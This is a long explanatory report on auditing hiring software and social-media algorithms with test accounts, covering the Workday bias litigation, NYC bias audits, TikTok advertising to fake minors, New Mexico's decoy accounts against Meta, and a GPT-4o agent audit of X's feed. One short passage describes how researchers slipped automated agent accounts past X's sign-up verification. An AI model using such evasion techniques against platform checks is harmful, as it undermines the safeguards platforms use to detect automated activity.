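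She also let Workday keep the data from its internal bias tests secret from the people suing it. Workday's lawyers had chosen that data to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected it, even though Workday advertises that it tests for bias. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias tests so that privilege covers those too. The ruling is close to the opposite of the Dutch decision against Meta, which lost after it couldn't show that it monitored its algorithm.

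Beeler did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it files with the government, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. Workday also had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, according to a summary by the business news site PYMNTS.

### The summer rulings of 2026

By this time the plaintiffs had added claims under California law and a claim of sex discrimination. Workday argued that California's law couldn't protect people in other states who applied for jobs in other states. On 22 June 2026 Lin disagreed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that Workday can be liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not the employer is also liable. If the ruling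 stands, an applicant anywhere in the country may be able to sue a California vendor under California law.

Lin also allowed a disability claim based on proxies. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring software can infer illness from information such as medical leave and then screen people out. A name-swapping test wouldn't detect that either. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and a theory that treated Workday as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. These rulings determined only what the plaintiffs may try to prove.

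Workday called the claims false. It said its technology looks only at qualifications and its tools don't make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal early on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Workday can raise the point again after a final judgment, so the age claim could still fail on that legal question, regardless of how the software works.

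### Two accounts of the same rejections

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve nationwide classes for claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so it learns to favour people who resemble the current staff. They say details on a résumé can reveal a protected characteristic, such as the mention of Morehouse College, a historically Black college, on Mobley's. They also cite the quick rejections as a sign that nobody was assessing applicants individually. Workday disputes the claim about training.

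Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and one asking Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both. Lin has not yet ruled on the arguments in these filings or in the plaintiffs' motion. The hearing on both sides' requests is set for 9 March 2027.

Workday argues, most importantly, that "there is no evidence" its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the at least 15,000 people who joined. If that is right, most of them don't belong in the collective as Lin defined it. The plaintiffs can fairly reply that applicants could not be expected to have this evidence. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. But the plaintiffs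 have had more than a year to get such records from Workday or its customers, and a court can't keep people in a collective by assuming that the missing records would favour them.

Workday also notes that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the challenged features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This seriously weakens the inference that Workday's software caused the rejections because the employers all used it. Over 80% of these employers used Workday without the features that the plaintiffs blame, so most of the rejections must have had some other cause.

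It is much weaker as evidence that the features do no harm. Suppose an older applicant has a 4% chance of an interview at employers with the features off and a 2% chance at employers with them on. People who get interviews have less reason to join a lawsuit, and those who have had none will report only rejections from both kinds of employer. Their reports about the two kinds would look the same even though the software had halved their chances. To detect the difference, someone would need a sample of applicants chosen without regard to how they fared, and younger applicants to compare them with.

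In its filings, Workday also criticises the plaintiffs' expert. It says the expert didn't analyse age, because the data from discovery doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Since a disparate impact claim requires both a disparity and a cause, this would be a serious gap in the age case. But this is Workday's description of the expert's work, and Workday had no reason to dwell on anything that helped the plaintiffs. The age data is missing partly because of the ruling that Workday needn't hand over its customers' records. The plaintiffs might have used graduation years instead, as Lin suggested in 2025, if they could have got them.

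Finally, Workday argues that the lawsuit doesn't concern a single system. The three challenged features are Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, which both rate how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer configures them and makes its own decisions. Lin considered a version of this argument in 2025 and held that differences between employers needn't prevent a collective action if statistics could show the overall effect. She cited a case in which the retailer Costco had unsuccessfully asked for a separate analysis of each region. But she said Workday could later present evidence that its AI didn't work uniformly, and she was discussing a looser standard than the one she will apply in March.

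If Lin breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually. Probably few would, because each would need an expert and would have to fight over records just for their own job applications.

### What New York City's bias audits tell applicants

New York City tried to spare applicants some of this with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary and notify candidates beforehand. For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the main figure in the summary is

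impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 30% of white men and 24% of Black women, and no group does better than white men, the ratio for Black women is 0.80. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined.

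An applicant can therefore learn from the summary that a tool exists and that some groups do worse on it, which is more than Mobley knew. But the audits don't have to cover age or disability, so they would be no help to the people in the Workday age collective. The auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. If nine employers of equal size have a ratio of 0.99 and a tenth has 0.60, the combined figure can be about 0.95, and an applicant to the tenth will see nothing wrong. The ratios describe groups, so an applicant still can't learn their own score or whether the recruiter considered it.

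The law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and the employer decides whether its tool does. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices. Each of the other employers may have broken the law, used no tool it covers, or decided that its recruiters have enough say to exempt it. An outsider can't tell which of these is true, and the paper's title refers to this problem.

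The city's enforcement hasn't cleared this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible, covering July 2023 to June 2025, and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The city had misrouted complaints and checked the published bias audits only superficially. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to as much as $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so they could add up for an employer that the department pursued.

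Enforcement that depends on complaints was bound to work poorly here, because applicants have to suspect a tool before they can complain about it. From 1 October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell people more, including the tool's trade name and the kinds of data it uses. In a Californian lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, the plaintiffs argue that the hiring-software company Eightfold compiles profiles and scores of applicants without proper disclosure, and that consumer-reporting law applies. That law lets people see the reports that credit bureaus keep on them and dispute errors. If the plaintiffs win, applicants might be able to find out whether a vendor had scored them by asking it for their scores.

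## Test accounts posing as minors on TikTok and Meta's platforms

TikTok and Instagram ask new users for little more than a date of birth, so posing as a teenager there is much easier than posing as a job applicant with a believable career. Researchers in Slovakia used fake teenage accounts to see what advertising TikTok shows to 16- and 17-year-olds, and state investigators in New Mexico used them to see what would reach a 13-year-old on Facebook and Instagram. The state later won $375 million in penalties from Meta, though by then it also had the company's internal documents.

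### How the TikTok accounts worked

To find out whether a platform treats minors differently, a tester needs accounts that differ only in age. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) started with four pairs of accounts, with one account in each pair posing as a minor aged 16 or 17 and the other as an adult aged 20 or 21. They kept the age gap small so that any difference would reflect legal status more than generational tastes. Both accounts in a pair had the same sex and the same single interest, either beauty, fitness, gaming or politics.

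The accounts first had to acquire that interest. For a day, a script searched TikTok for terms such as "skincare", and a language model read the details of each video and judged whether it was on topic. If it was, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. This went on until the account had watched 25 relevant videos or considered 51. Then, in December 2025, each account spent an hour a day for ten days on the "For You" page, which TikTok fills with videos it expects the user to like. The script treated on-topic videos as before, skipped the others immediately and recorded everything. (The language model only sorted videos. In some newer audits, it runs the whole account.)

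Any other difference between the accounts could also change what they are shown. Advertisers buy ad space by country, so all the accounts connected through household internet addresses in Germany, which also brought them under EU law. They all used the same desktop browser, because TikTok's website and app display some things differently. The two accounts in each pair ran at the same time, since an advertiser may spend its daily budget by noon.

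That still leaves random variation. Two identical accounts will come to be shown different videos, because a video that one happens to get early on affects what it gets next. Running several identical accounts would have measured this variation, but Solarova and colleagues ran only one of each kind. If age made no difference to the number of advertisements, a single minor's account would still get fewer than a single adult's half the time. With five of each, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten are the minors, so all five minors' accounts would get fewer than every adult's by chance only once in 252 tries.

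After the ten days, a second model labelled every video from three still frames:

- A *formal ad* had the "Sponsored" or "Ad" tag that TikTok adds when somebody buys advertising from it.
- A *disclosed ad* had a "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content" tag, which creators have to switch on themselves.
- An *undisclosed ad* had no tag but looked commercial, for example because it showed a discount code.
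- Everything else was a non-ad.

Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand, and each agreed with the model's category about nine times in ten. They dropped the pair of politics accounts, whose feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics that people also found hard to classify. Nobody could see whether anyone had been paid for the videos. The model was told to treat a visible product name or price as a sign of undisclosed advertising, so some of the videos it flagged may just show people who like a product they bought.

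### What TikTok showed them

The six remaining accounts were shown 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. In the table, "promotions" combines disclosed and undisclosed ads. The last column shows how common the account's topic was among promotions shown to the other two accounts in its age group.

| Account | Videos | Formal ads | Promotions | Promotions matching its interest | Same topic, other accounts |
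|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 651 | 21 | 148 | 92% | 6% |
| Beauty, 21 | 1,088 | 6 | 240 | 64% | 4% |
| Fitness, 17 | 876 | 0 | 45 | 89% | 5% |
| Fitness, 20 | 2,341 | 301 | 233 | 92% | 25% |
| Gaming, 16 | 868 | 7 | 44 | 93% | 0% |
| Gaming, 21 | 1,271 | 208 | 93 | 88% | 1% |

TikTok showed the adult accounts 515 formal ads in total and the minor accounts 28. This suggests that TikTok holds back formal ads from minors, but three pairs of accounts are too few to separate the effect of age from other influences. The adult accounts' counts ranged from 6 to 301, so something other than age matters a great deal. The adult beauty account got the 6, fewer than its 16-year-old counterpart.

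Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok follows EU law by not targeting formal ads at minors based on their interests. The evidence for this is weak because it rests on only 28 ads. The 17-year-old saw no formal ads. For the 16-year-old gamer, 3 of 7 formal ads were about gaming, compared with 2 of 21 for the other minors. A two-proportion test gives a z of 1.99, just over the significance threshold, but the test is unreliable with such small numbers. An exact calculation puts the probability of a gap that large arising by chance at about 8%. The researchers sensibly draw no conclusion from the gap, but a sample this small could also have missed targeting as strong as the adults received.

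The result for promotions is much firmer. Of the 237 promotions shown to minors, 217 matched the account's interest, and 223 had no disclosure tag. Videos within one feed aren't independent of each other, so counting accounts is safer. If each of the six feeds had settled on one of the three topics at random, the chance of all six matching their account's interest would have been 1 in 729.

The researchers define the *profiling effect* as

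profiling effect = share of the account's ads that match its interest − share on that topic among other accounts of the same age

For promotions shown to minors, the effect was 84 to 93 percentage points, which the researchers describe as five to eight times the effect for formal ads shown to adults (10 to 16 points). The audit shows that TikTok personalises promotional videos for minors about as strongly as it does for adults. It doesn't show that TikTok targets promotions any more closely than other videos, because the "For You" page is designed to show gaming videos to people who watch them, and some gaming videos are promotional. Testing that would require the match rate for ordinary videos, but the researchers give topics only for the ads.

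### Promotion that the law doesn't count as advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors. But under the Act, something is an advertisement only if the platform is paid specifically to promote it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer to make a video, and TikTok recommends it without being paid to, the ban doesn't stop TikTok from using a 16-year-old's viewing history to decide whether to show it.

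TikTok must also give creators a way to declare commercial content, and it does, but creators mostly don't use it. An EU-wide check found that only 20% of influencers systematically disclose advertising. Solarova and colleagues looked at 15 influencers popular with minors and found that some with hundreds of thousands of followers disclosed advertising only with a hashtag. EU consumer law also bans hidden marketing, but it doesn't specifically oblige platforms to find it or to stop personalising its delivery.

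The audit found that most of the commercial content shown to its accounts posing as minors fell outside the ban on profiling, and it did not find TikTok breaking the ban. The researchers want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose, require platforms to label what creators leave unlabelled, and extend the ban to all such advertising. But platforms would then have to decide which videos are commercial, and a model that is wrong one time in ten would mislabel many ordinary videos. TikTok could presumably do better, since it has far more data than three still frames.

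### Decoy children in New Mexico

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023 after a months-long undercover investigation. Engadget's *Meta faces another lawsuit over child safety* reports that his office had created Facebook and Instagram accounts for fictional children aged 14 and under, with AI-generated profile photos. The best known was "Issa Bee", a 13-year-old from Albuquerque. Most of her followers were men between 18 and 40, according to the complaint as quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook and Instagram accused of allowing predators to share tips*, and strangers sent her explicit images several times a week.

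The investigators also invented a mother for her and hinted on the mother's Facebook profile that she was interested in trafficking her daughter. The state alleged that Meta didn't detect or disable that account, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Platforms Connects Children With Predators, New Mexico Says*.

In May 2024 the state arrested three men who had allegedly written to the decoy accounts and solicited the fake children for sex. Two of them had gone to a motel where they allegedly expected to meet a 12-year-old girl, the broadcaster KVIA reported.

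That month Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused to dismiss the case. He rejected Meta's claim to immunity under Section 230 but removed Mark Zuckerberg as a defendant, according to Tech Policy Press's case timeline. By October the state was asking the court to make Meta produce documents. The decoys therefore helped the state get to discovery, though the complaint also relied on what Meta had heard from its own staff.

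### Meta's challenge and the verdict

Meta called the investigation "ethically compromised" and told jurors that the state had "cherry-picked" its evidence. Before trial, Biedscheid denied a motion to exclude the undercover material, according to *New Mexico Accuses Meta of Egregious Harm to Children in Court Case* in Daily Citizen, which is published by the campaign group Focus on the Family. But a week before the verdict, Hughes (2026) reported in *Meta defense in New Mexico trial rebuts 'marketplace for predators' allegation* that Meta had gotten most of the information about the state's civil investigation thrown out. Both reports can be right if the judge allowed the subject in general but excluded much of the detail during the trial. It is unclear how much of the decoy evidence the jurors saw.

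The jurors also saw a great deal of other evidence. The Journal's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* lists internal correspondence and reports, along with testimony from executives, engineers, whistleblowers, psychiatric experts and local teachers. The state's lawyers argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe while knowing they weren't.

On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. To count the violations, it had to decide how many people under 18 in the state would not have used the platforms if they had been properly told of the risks. The jury settled on 37,500 users and two violations for each, one for misrepresenting safety and one for "unconscionable practices", according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). At the maximum of $5,000 per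 violation, the penalty came to $375 million. The state had sought more than $2 billion, based on all 207,800 of Meta's monthly teenage users in New Mexico.

A handful of decoys can't supply a number like 37,500. The penalty depended on how many real teenagers Meta had misled, and no fake account was ever misled about anything. (In September 2026 a jury found violations of the same Act in a separate New Mexico case against Meta, begun in 2021, according to New Mexico Courts.)

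### What the judge relied on

Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, and ruled on 6 August that they were. The First Judicial District Court's 67-page *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) doesn't mention the decoy accounts.

On sexual exploitation, the judge instead cited Meta's own research. In a June 2019 test, the company found that teenagers made up 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes. In an internal chat from October 2020, an employee wrote that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of the adult-minor connections that broke Meta's rules. Four decoy accounts could at most have shown that such recommendations happened. Outsiders could not have calculated either figure, because that requires a list of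 suspected groomers and a record of every connection.

The documents also showed what Meta knew, which mattered because New Mexico's nuisance statute required the state to prove that Meta acted knowingly. For any public nuisance, the state also had to show an effect on a considerable number of people or on the community's interests. The judge drew on health surveys, teachers, doctors and police for evidence of those effects.

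The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, and to change how Facebook and Instagram treat minors in New Mexico for five years. Among other things, Meta must limit them to 90 hours a month and stop recommending their accounts to adults they aren't connected to. He refused to order a redesign of the recommendation algorithms, partly because he thought such an order would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta has said it will appeal (ABC News, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). If it posts a bond, the five years won't run while the appeal is pending.

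### Scripted accounts and real children

The accounts in the TikTok audit did not behave like real 16-year-olds. Each had one interest, liked every video about it and skipped everything else within moments. The accounts were a few days old and were used on a desktop computer. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that real teenagers have overlapping interests and that TikTok may treat older accounts differently. They still call their findings generalisable to other topics and places, but six accounts in one country can't support that claim. A real teenager who likes gaming, football and one particular singer would probably see a lower share of gaming promotions than 93%, but the audit can't show how much lower.

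Investigators built the New Mexico decoys to look vulnerable, and a girl whose mother hints that she is for sale will attract more predators than most 13-year-olds do. Meta's complaint about cherry-picking therefore has a fair basis if the state meant the decoys to show what an ordinary child experiences.

The state's four child accounts were registered with false birth dates but posted as much younger children, according to The Western Journal's *Attorney General Alleges Facebook Has 'Become a Marketplace for Predators'*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Protections that depend on the registered age may therefore never have applied. These accounts tested whether Meta would notice a child who had lied about her age, whereas the TikTok accounts tested how a platform treats users who declare that they are minors. Children do lie about their age. Meta argued at length at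 trial that adolescents get round its age checks, and Zuckerberg told jurors in a Los Angeles case that there are "a meaningful number of people who lie about their age", as CBS News reported.

A test account can show what a system permits, even if it can't show how often it happens. If a stranger can send an explicit picture to an account that is plainly a child's, nothing in the system reliably prevents it. This answers the realism objection, because the account doesn't have to be typical and only has to do things a real child could do, such as posting about school. As with the Google Photos label, one case is enough, and no matching adult account is needed for comparison.

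### Claims that need only one failure

A few legal claims need little more evidence than test accounts provide. If a company promises that something can't happen on its service, one good test can prove the promise false. New Mexico's deception claim was partly of this kind, but the state also had to show how many teenagers the statements affected. Flat prohibitions, such as the EU ban on profiled advertising to minors, are similar. The ban has no exception for rare cases, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that the accounts were typical. It would still need several accounts, because a single gaming ad shown to a gamer could be a coincidence. Claims about nuisance, compensation or the size of a penalty depend on how many real people were harmed, which scripted accounts can't establish.

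Test accounts may be most useful for checking whether Meta obeys the August order, which requires it to prevent adults from messaging New Mexico users under 18 unless the two are already connected. A tester with one adult account and one teenage account could check this in minutes, without involving a real child or predator, and a message that got through would be evidence of a breach. Someone will have to do this checking, because the judge rejected the state's request for an independent monitor and left it to the state to return to court if Meta falls short.

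Meta's rules against fake accounts hinder this kind of testing. Fortune (2026) reported that the state had asked in April for its undercover accounts to be reinstated, which suggests that Meta had taken them down. The order doesn't require Meta to restore them.

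## AI agents as test users: an audit of X's feed

The TikTok test accounts followed a fixed rule, liking every video on one topic and skipping the rest. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, instead had AI agents run test accounts on X and react to each post in character. The agents browsed X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. X's algorithm showed them more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than a chronological feed did. The evidence that X also responded to an account's age, sex or location is much weaker.

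### Fourteen invented Americans

The agents played 14 personas. The researchers drew each persona's age, sex, race, education and city at random from US population figures, giving more weight to the ages that use X most. They also gave each persona a political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives" or "Outsider Left", from the nine that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, uses to classify Americans. Eight personas leaned left and six leaned right. A short prompt described the persona to GPT-4o, the language model that chose each agent's actions.

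The plan was to run 80 accounts per persona, or 1,120 in all. Each persona's accounts formed four groups of 20. One group showed X the persona's own details, and each of the others changed a single detail:

- The location group connected through an internet address in another state.
- The age group gave a birth date from another age bracket.
- The gender group used display names typical of the other sex.

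The prompt stayed the same in all four groups. One persona, for example, was a Black woman under 30 in Tennessee with Outsider Left views. In the age group, her accounts gave birth dates that made her at least 65, but GPT-4o still had instructions to act as a woman under 30.

Each agent first picked some accounts to follow from X's suggestions. It then browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, dividing its sessions equally between two feeds. X's algorithm selects the posts in the "For You" feed, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The "Following" feed contains posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The agent could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, and was prompted to do one of the first three at least once every five posts. Over 243,259 decisions, the agents opened the replies 57% of the time, ignored the post 37% of the time,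 liked it 6% of the time and followed only 13 authors.

### Separating a trait from behaviour

Morosini and colleagues wanted to know how X responds to a visible trait when behaviour stays the same. They write this as

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

S is the signal, or what X can observe about the account holder, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of it, such as birth dates that make the user 60 or 25. π is the behaviour policy, the rule that determines how the user reacts to a post. Here the policy is GPT-4o with one persona's prompt. Y is the outcome, such as the share of political posts in the feed. E is the expected value, or the average over many accounts, and the vertical bar means "given". Δ is the change in the average outcome when X receives a different birth date but the user follows the same rule.

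Suppose X would show these shares of political posts:

| | Birth date says 25 | Birth date says 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves like a typical 25-year-old | 20% | 22% |
| Behaves like a typical 60-year-old | 30% | 32% |

Among ordinary users, the gap between the top left cell and the bottom right one is 12 percentage points. Only 2 of those points come from the birth date, and the other 10 come from what older people tend to click on. Hardly any real users fall in the other two cells, which combine one age group's birth date with the other's clicking habits, but an agent can be set up to fill them.

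The policy stays fixed in this design, but the agent's actions depend on what X shows it. If X shows the "older" account slightly more politics in the first hour, the agent has more political posts to react to, and X may respond by showing it still more. Δ includes this feedback. That is appropriate for measuring what a user ends up seeing, but it means a large Δ can result from a small initial difference in treatment.

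### What the algorithm added

To compare the two feeds, the researchers calculated

amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

The For You column below follows from the other figures.

| Type of post | Following | For You | Amplification | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
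| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |

Toxic posts increased by the largest percentage, but that meant only one or two extra posts in every hundred. Almost all of the increase was among left-leaning personas, for whom the algorithm amplified toxic posts by 80%. For right-leaning personas, the estimate was −4%, with an interval that included zero. Both sides got more right-leaning posts, by 22% and 25%, and right-leaning personas also got 17% fewer left-leaning posts. With only six or eight personas on each side, one unusual persona could shift these figures a lot.

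The Following feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because the agents chose whom to follow from a list that X supplied. If the left-leaning agents picked mostly sober news organisations, their Following feeds would contain very little toxicity, so an ordinary amount in For You would look like strong amplification.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid real American users to run a browser extension in the summer of 2023. It saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, and 784 people ran it at the start of the study. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, close to the agents' 23%. This match is a reassuring check on the agents' overall result, since the two studies differed in year, users and labelling method.

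The results for agents and real users match less well when split by political side. Among real Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one. Among Republicans and independents, it rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. For the agents, the relative increase was about the same on both sides. The two studies measured slightly different things, so they don't contradict each other, but the overall figure has better support than the figures for each side.

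Gauthier and colleagues could also measure the feed's effects on people, by randomly assigning users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events, and became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who moved the other way kept following the accounts they already followed. Agents that follow 13 authors in 24 days would miss the feed's influence on whom people choose to follow, and they have no political opinions to measure.

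### Age, sex and location

The researchers next tested whether the three signals changed how much the algorithm added, measured as the For You share minus the Following share. They tested each signal on six outcomes (the five above and posts by widely followed authors), making 18 tests across all personas. Two had p-values below 0.05. An older birth date added 0.8 points of toxic content, and a more urban location removed 1.6 points of polarising content. If none of the signals had any effect and the tests were independent, chance would produce two or more such results about 23% of the time.

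The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a study accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k ÷ 18. It then accepts the first k results. The two smallest p-values were 0.024 and 0.031, but they needed to be at most 0.0028 and 0.0056. No later position qualified either, so the correction accepted neither result.

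An average close to zero can hide effects that cancel out, as the effects of sex did in the Italian car insurance quotes. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated every effect separately for each persona, which gave 252 estimates (14 × 18). Of these, 26 were significant, while chance alone would produce about 13. For each outcome, they also ran a joint test of whether all 42 effects could be zero. All six tests rejected this, even after correction.

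Some of these effects are probably real, but perhaps half of the 26 results are false alarms, and nobody can tell which. The estimates also aren't independent, because all 18 of a persona's comparisons used the same baseline group, which averaged about 16 accounts. If those accounts happened to get unusual feeds, many estimates would move together. Standard errors based on so few accounts also tend to be slightly too small, which raises the false-alarm rate. If the real rate was 7% instead of 5%, chance would account for about 18 of the 26 results. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and rely on the joint tests, but those use the same small groups.

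The joint tests also don't quite show that the same change in gender or age affects different kinds of people differently. Eight personas changed from male to female and six from female to male, while nine became older and five younger. If X showed men more of something, the effects would be positive for some personas and negative for others, and the joint test would still reject zero. The 18 combined tests accounted for the direction of each change, but their intervals are wide enough to allow a modest consistent effect.

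One comparison was an accidental control. A persona from California had California as its "other" state, and the accounts' internet addresses varied only by state, so X received the same signal from both groups and any difference between them was noise. The paper counts this comparison among the 252 estimates, although it would have been more useful as a check on how much two identical groups differ by chance.

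### Does the model's bias cancel out?

GPT-4o is an imperfect imitation of a Tennessee graduate or a Nevada conservative. Morosini and colleagues argue that in the tests of age, sex and location, any "additive" bias cancels because the same model runs both groups. To see what this requires, let b(s) be the agent's outcome minus the outcome a real person would get under signal s. Then

agent's Δ = person's Δ + b(s₁) − b(s₀)

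If GPT-4o opens too many political threads, and this adds 5 points of political content to the feed whatever the account's birth date, the bias cancels out of Δ. But X might respond more strongly to clicks from older users. If the same behavior adds 8 points to the "older" account and 5 to the "younger" one, the agent's Δ will be 3 points too high.

The claim that bias cancels is also hard to reconcile with the audit's own conclusion that X's response to a signal depends on the persona. If swapping one persona for another can change that response, then swapping a person for GPT-4o's version of that person presumably can too. Because the researchers assigned the signals at random, the experiment does measure how X treats accounts run by GPT-4o. It can show how X treats women or pensioners only if the agents are realistic. The researchers accept that the model's habits may have affected the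 size of the amplification in the comparison of the two feeds.

Some of those habits were odd, since few people open the replies to more than half of the posts they see. GPT-4o also handled each post in a separate request with no record of earlier ones, so it treated the tenth post about a speech the same way as the first. An agent stayed on every post while the model processed it, even if it then ignored the post. X's published code includes five weights for time spent on a post, so a slow model may make an agent look interested. The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia, which ran the TikTok audit of minors, needed a fast model for its agents. Its *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) explains that on a 15-second video, a delay of more than a few seconds already signals interest.

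Describing a persona may not change an agent's behaviour very much. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, recorded two people watching short videos and had a model predict how long they would watch each one. Given only a description of the first viewer, who watched each video for 7.8 seconds on average, the model was off by an average of 6.7 seconds. Training on the viewer's past behaviour reduced the error to 5.1 seconds, and removing the description from the trained model made little difference. Two viewers are a tiny sample, but other studies have had similar results. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), more than 1,000 agents imitated real users discussing the 2024 election, and those with little information about their user often imitated them badly. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the agents' persona descriptions didn't help predict which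 forums they would use, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026).

### Getting past X's checks

X's verification checks stopped 294 of the planned accounts at sign-up, so 826 took part. The typical account was active for 12 days. To avoid detection, the researchers used home internet addresses, spread out the sign-ups, added human-like pauses and wrote software to answer X's verification emails.

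Sign-up losses differed somewhat between groups. Of the 280 accounts planned for each group, 219 got through in the baseline group and 191 in the location group. Differences that large across the four groups would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that X's checks treated the groups differently. Morosini and colleagues reason that failed sign-ups just reduce precision, because the accounts in a group are interchangeable. That holds as long as the checks don't depend on the signal under test. Otherwise, the surviving accounts in one group may be ones that X's systems rate as more trustworthy. X could also limit what a suspicious account sees without closing it, and these accounts may have looked suspicious because they were all new.

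The researchers don't give a cost. At a cent each, the model's decisions would have cost about $2,400, and the engineering and internet addresses probably cost more. KInIT couldn't fully automate sign-up either, because platforms ask for phone numbers and set puzzles designed to stop software.

### What the published code adds

The agents' results describe X as it was in late 2024. Bekavac and Mayer examined the code that X published in September 2025, excluding the parts that the current feed never runs.

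The code gives a fairly clear outline of the ranking. X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and drops those older than 48 hours. A model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each remaining post in 15 different ways, such as liking or replying. The post's score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

where each p is a predicted probability and each w is the weight X gives that kind of engagement. Further multipliers follow. By default, a reply from a stranger keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. But the prediction model is missing from the release, and every weight in the published code is zero, because X sets the real values elsewhere.

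| Question | Agents on X | Published code |
|---|---|---|
| Did the algorithm add right-leaning posts? | Yes, for these accounts | Can't tell |
| Can X label posts as left or right? | Can't tell | Yes, using its Grok language model |
| Does a paid checkmark increase reach? | Not tested | It goes into the ranking model, with unknown effect |
| Which kinds of engagement count most? | Can't tell | Lists the kinds but not their weights |

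A comment in the code describes the political label as "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step in the release that uses it. This doesn't conflict with the agents' results, because a model that predicts engagement can rank right-leaning posts higher without using a political label if those posts draw more replies.

Code can also mislead auditors. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Some of the old code is still in the release, but the current feed doesn't run it. An auditor who didn't check this could have reported a boost that no longer exists. To find out whether paying still helps in some less direct way, outside testers could post similar messages from paid and unpaid accounts and compare the view counts.

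Elon Musk announced a major overhaul of X's recommendation system in December 2024, weeks after the agents stopped, and said in May 2025 that a light version of Grok would replace the algorithm. In January 2026, X published a rewritten version of its code, which Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse. Neither audit therefore describes the feed people see in late 2026. Repeating the agent audit, whose prompts are public, would at least show whether the amplification has persisted.

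### Models that plan tests and label results

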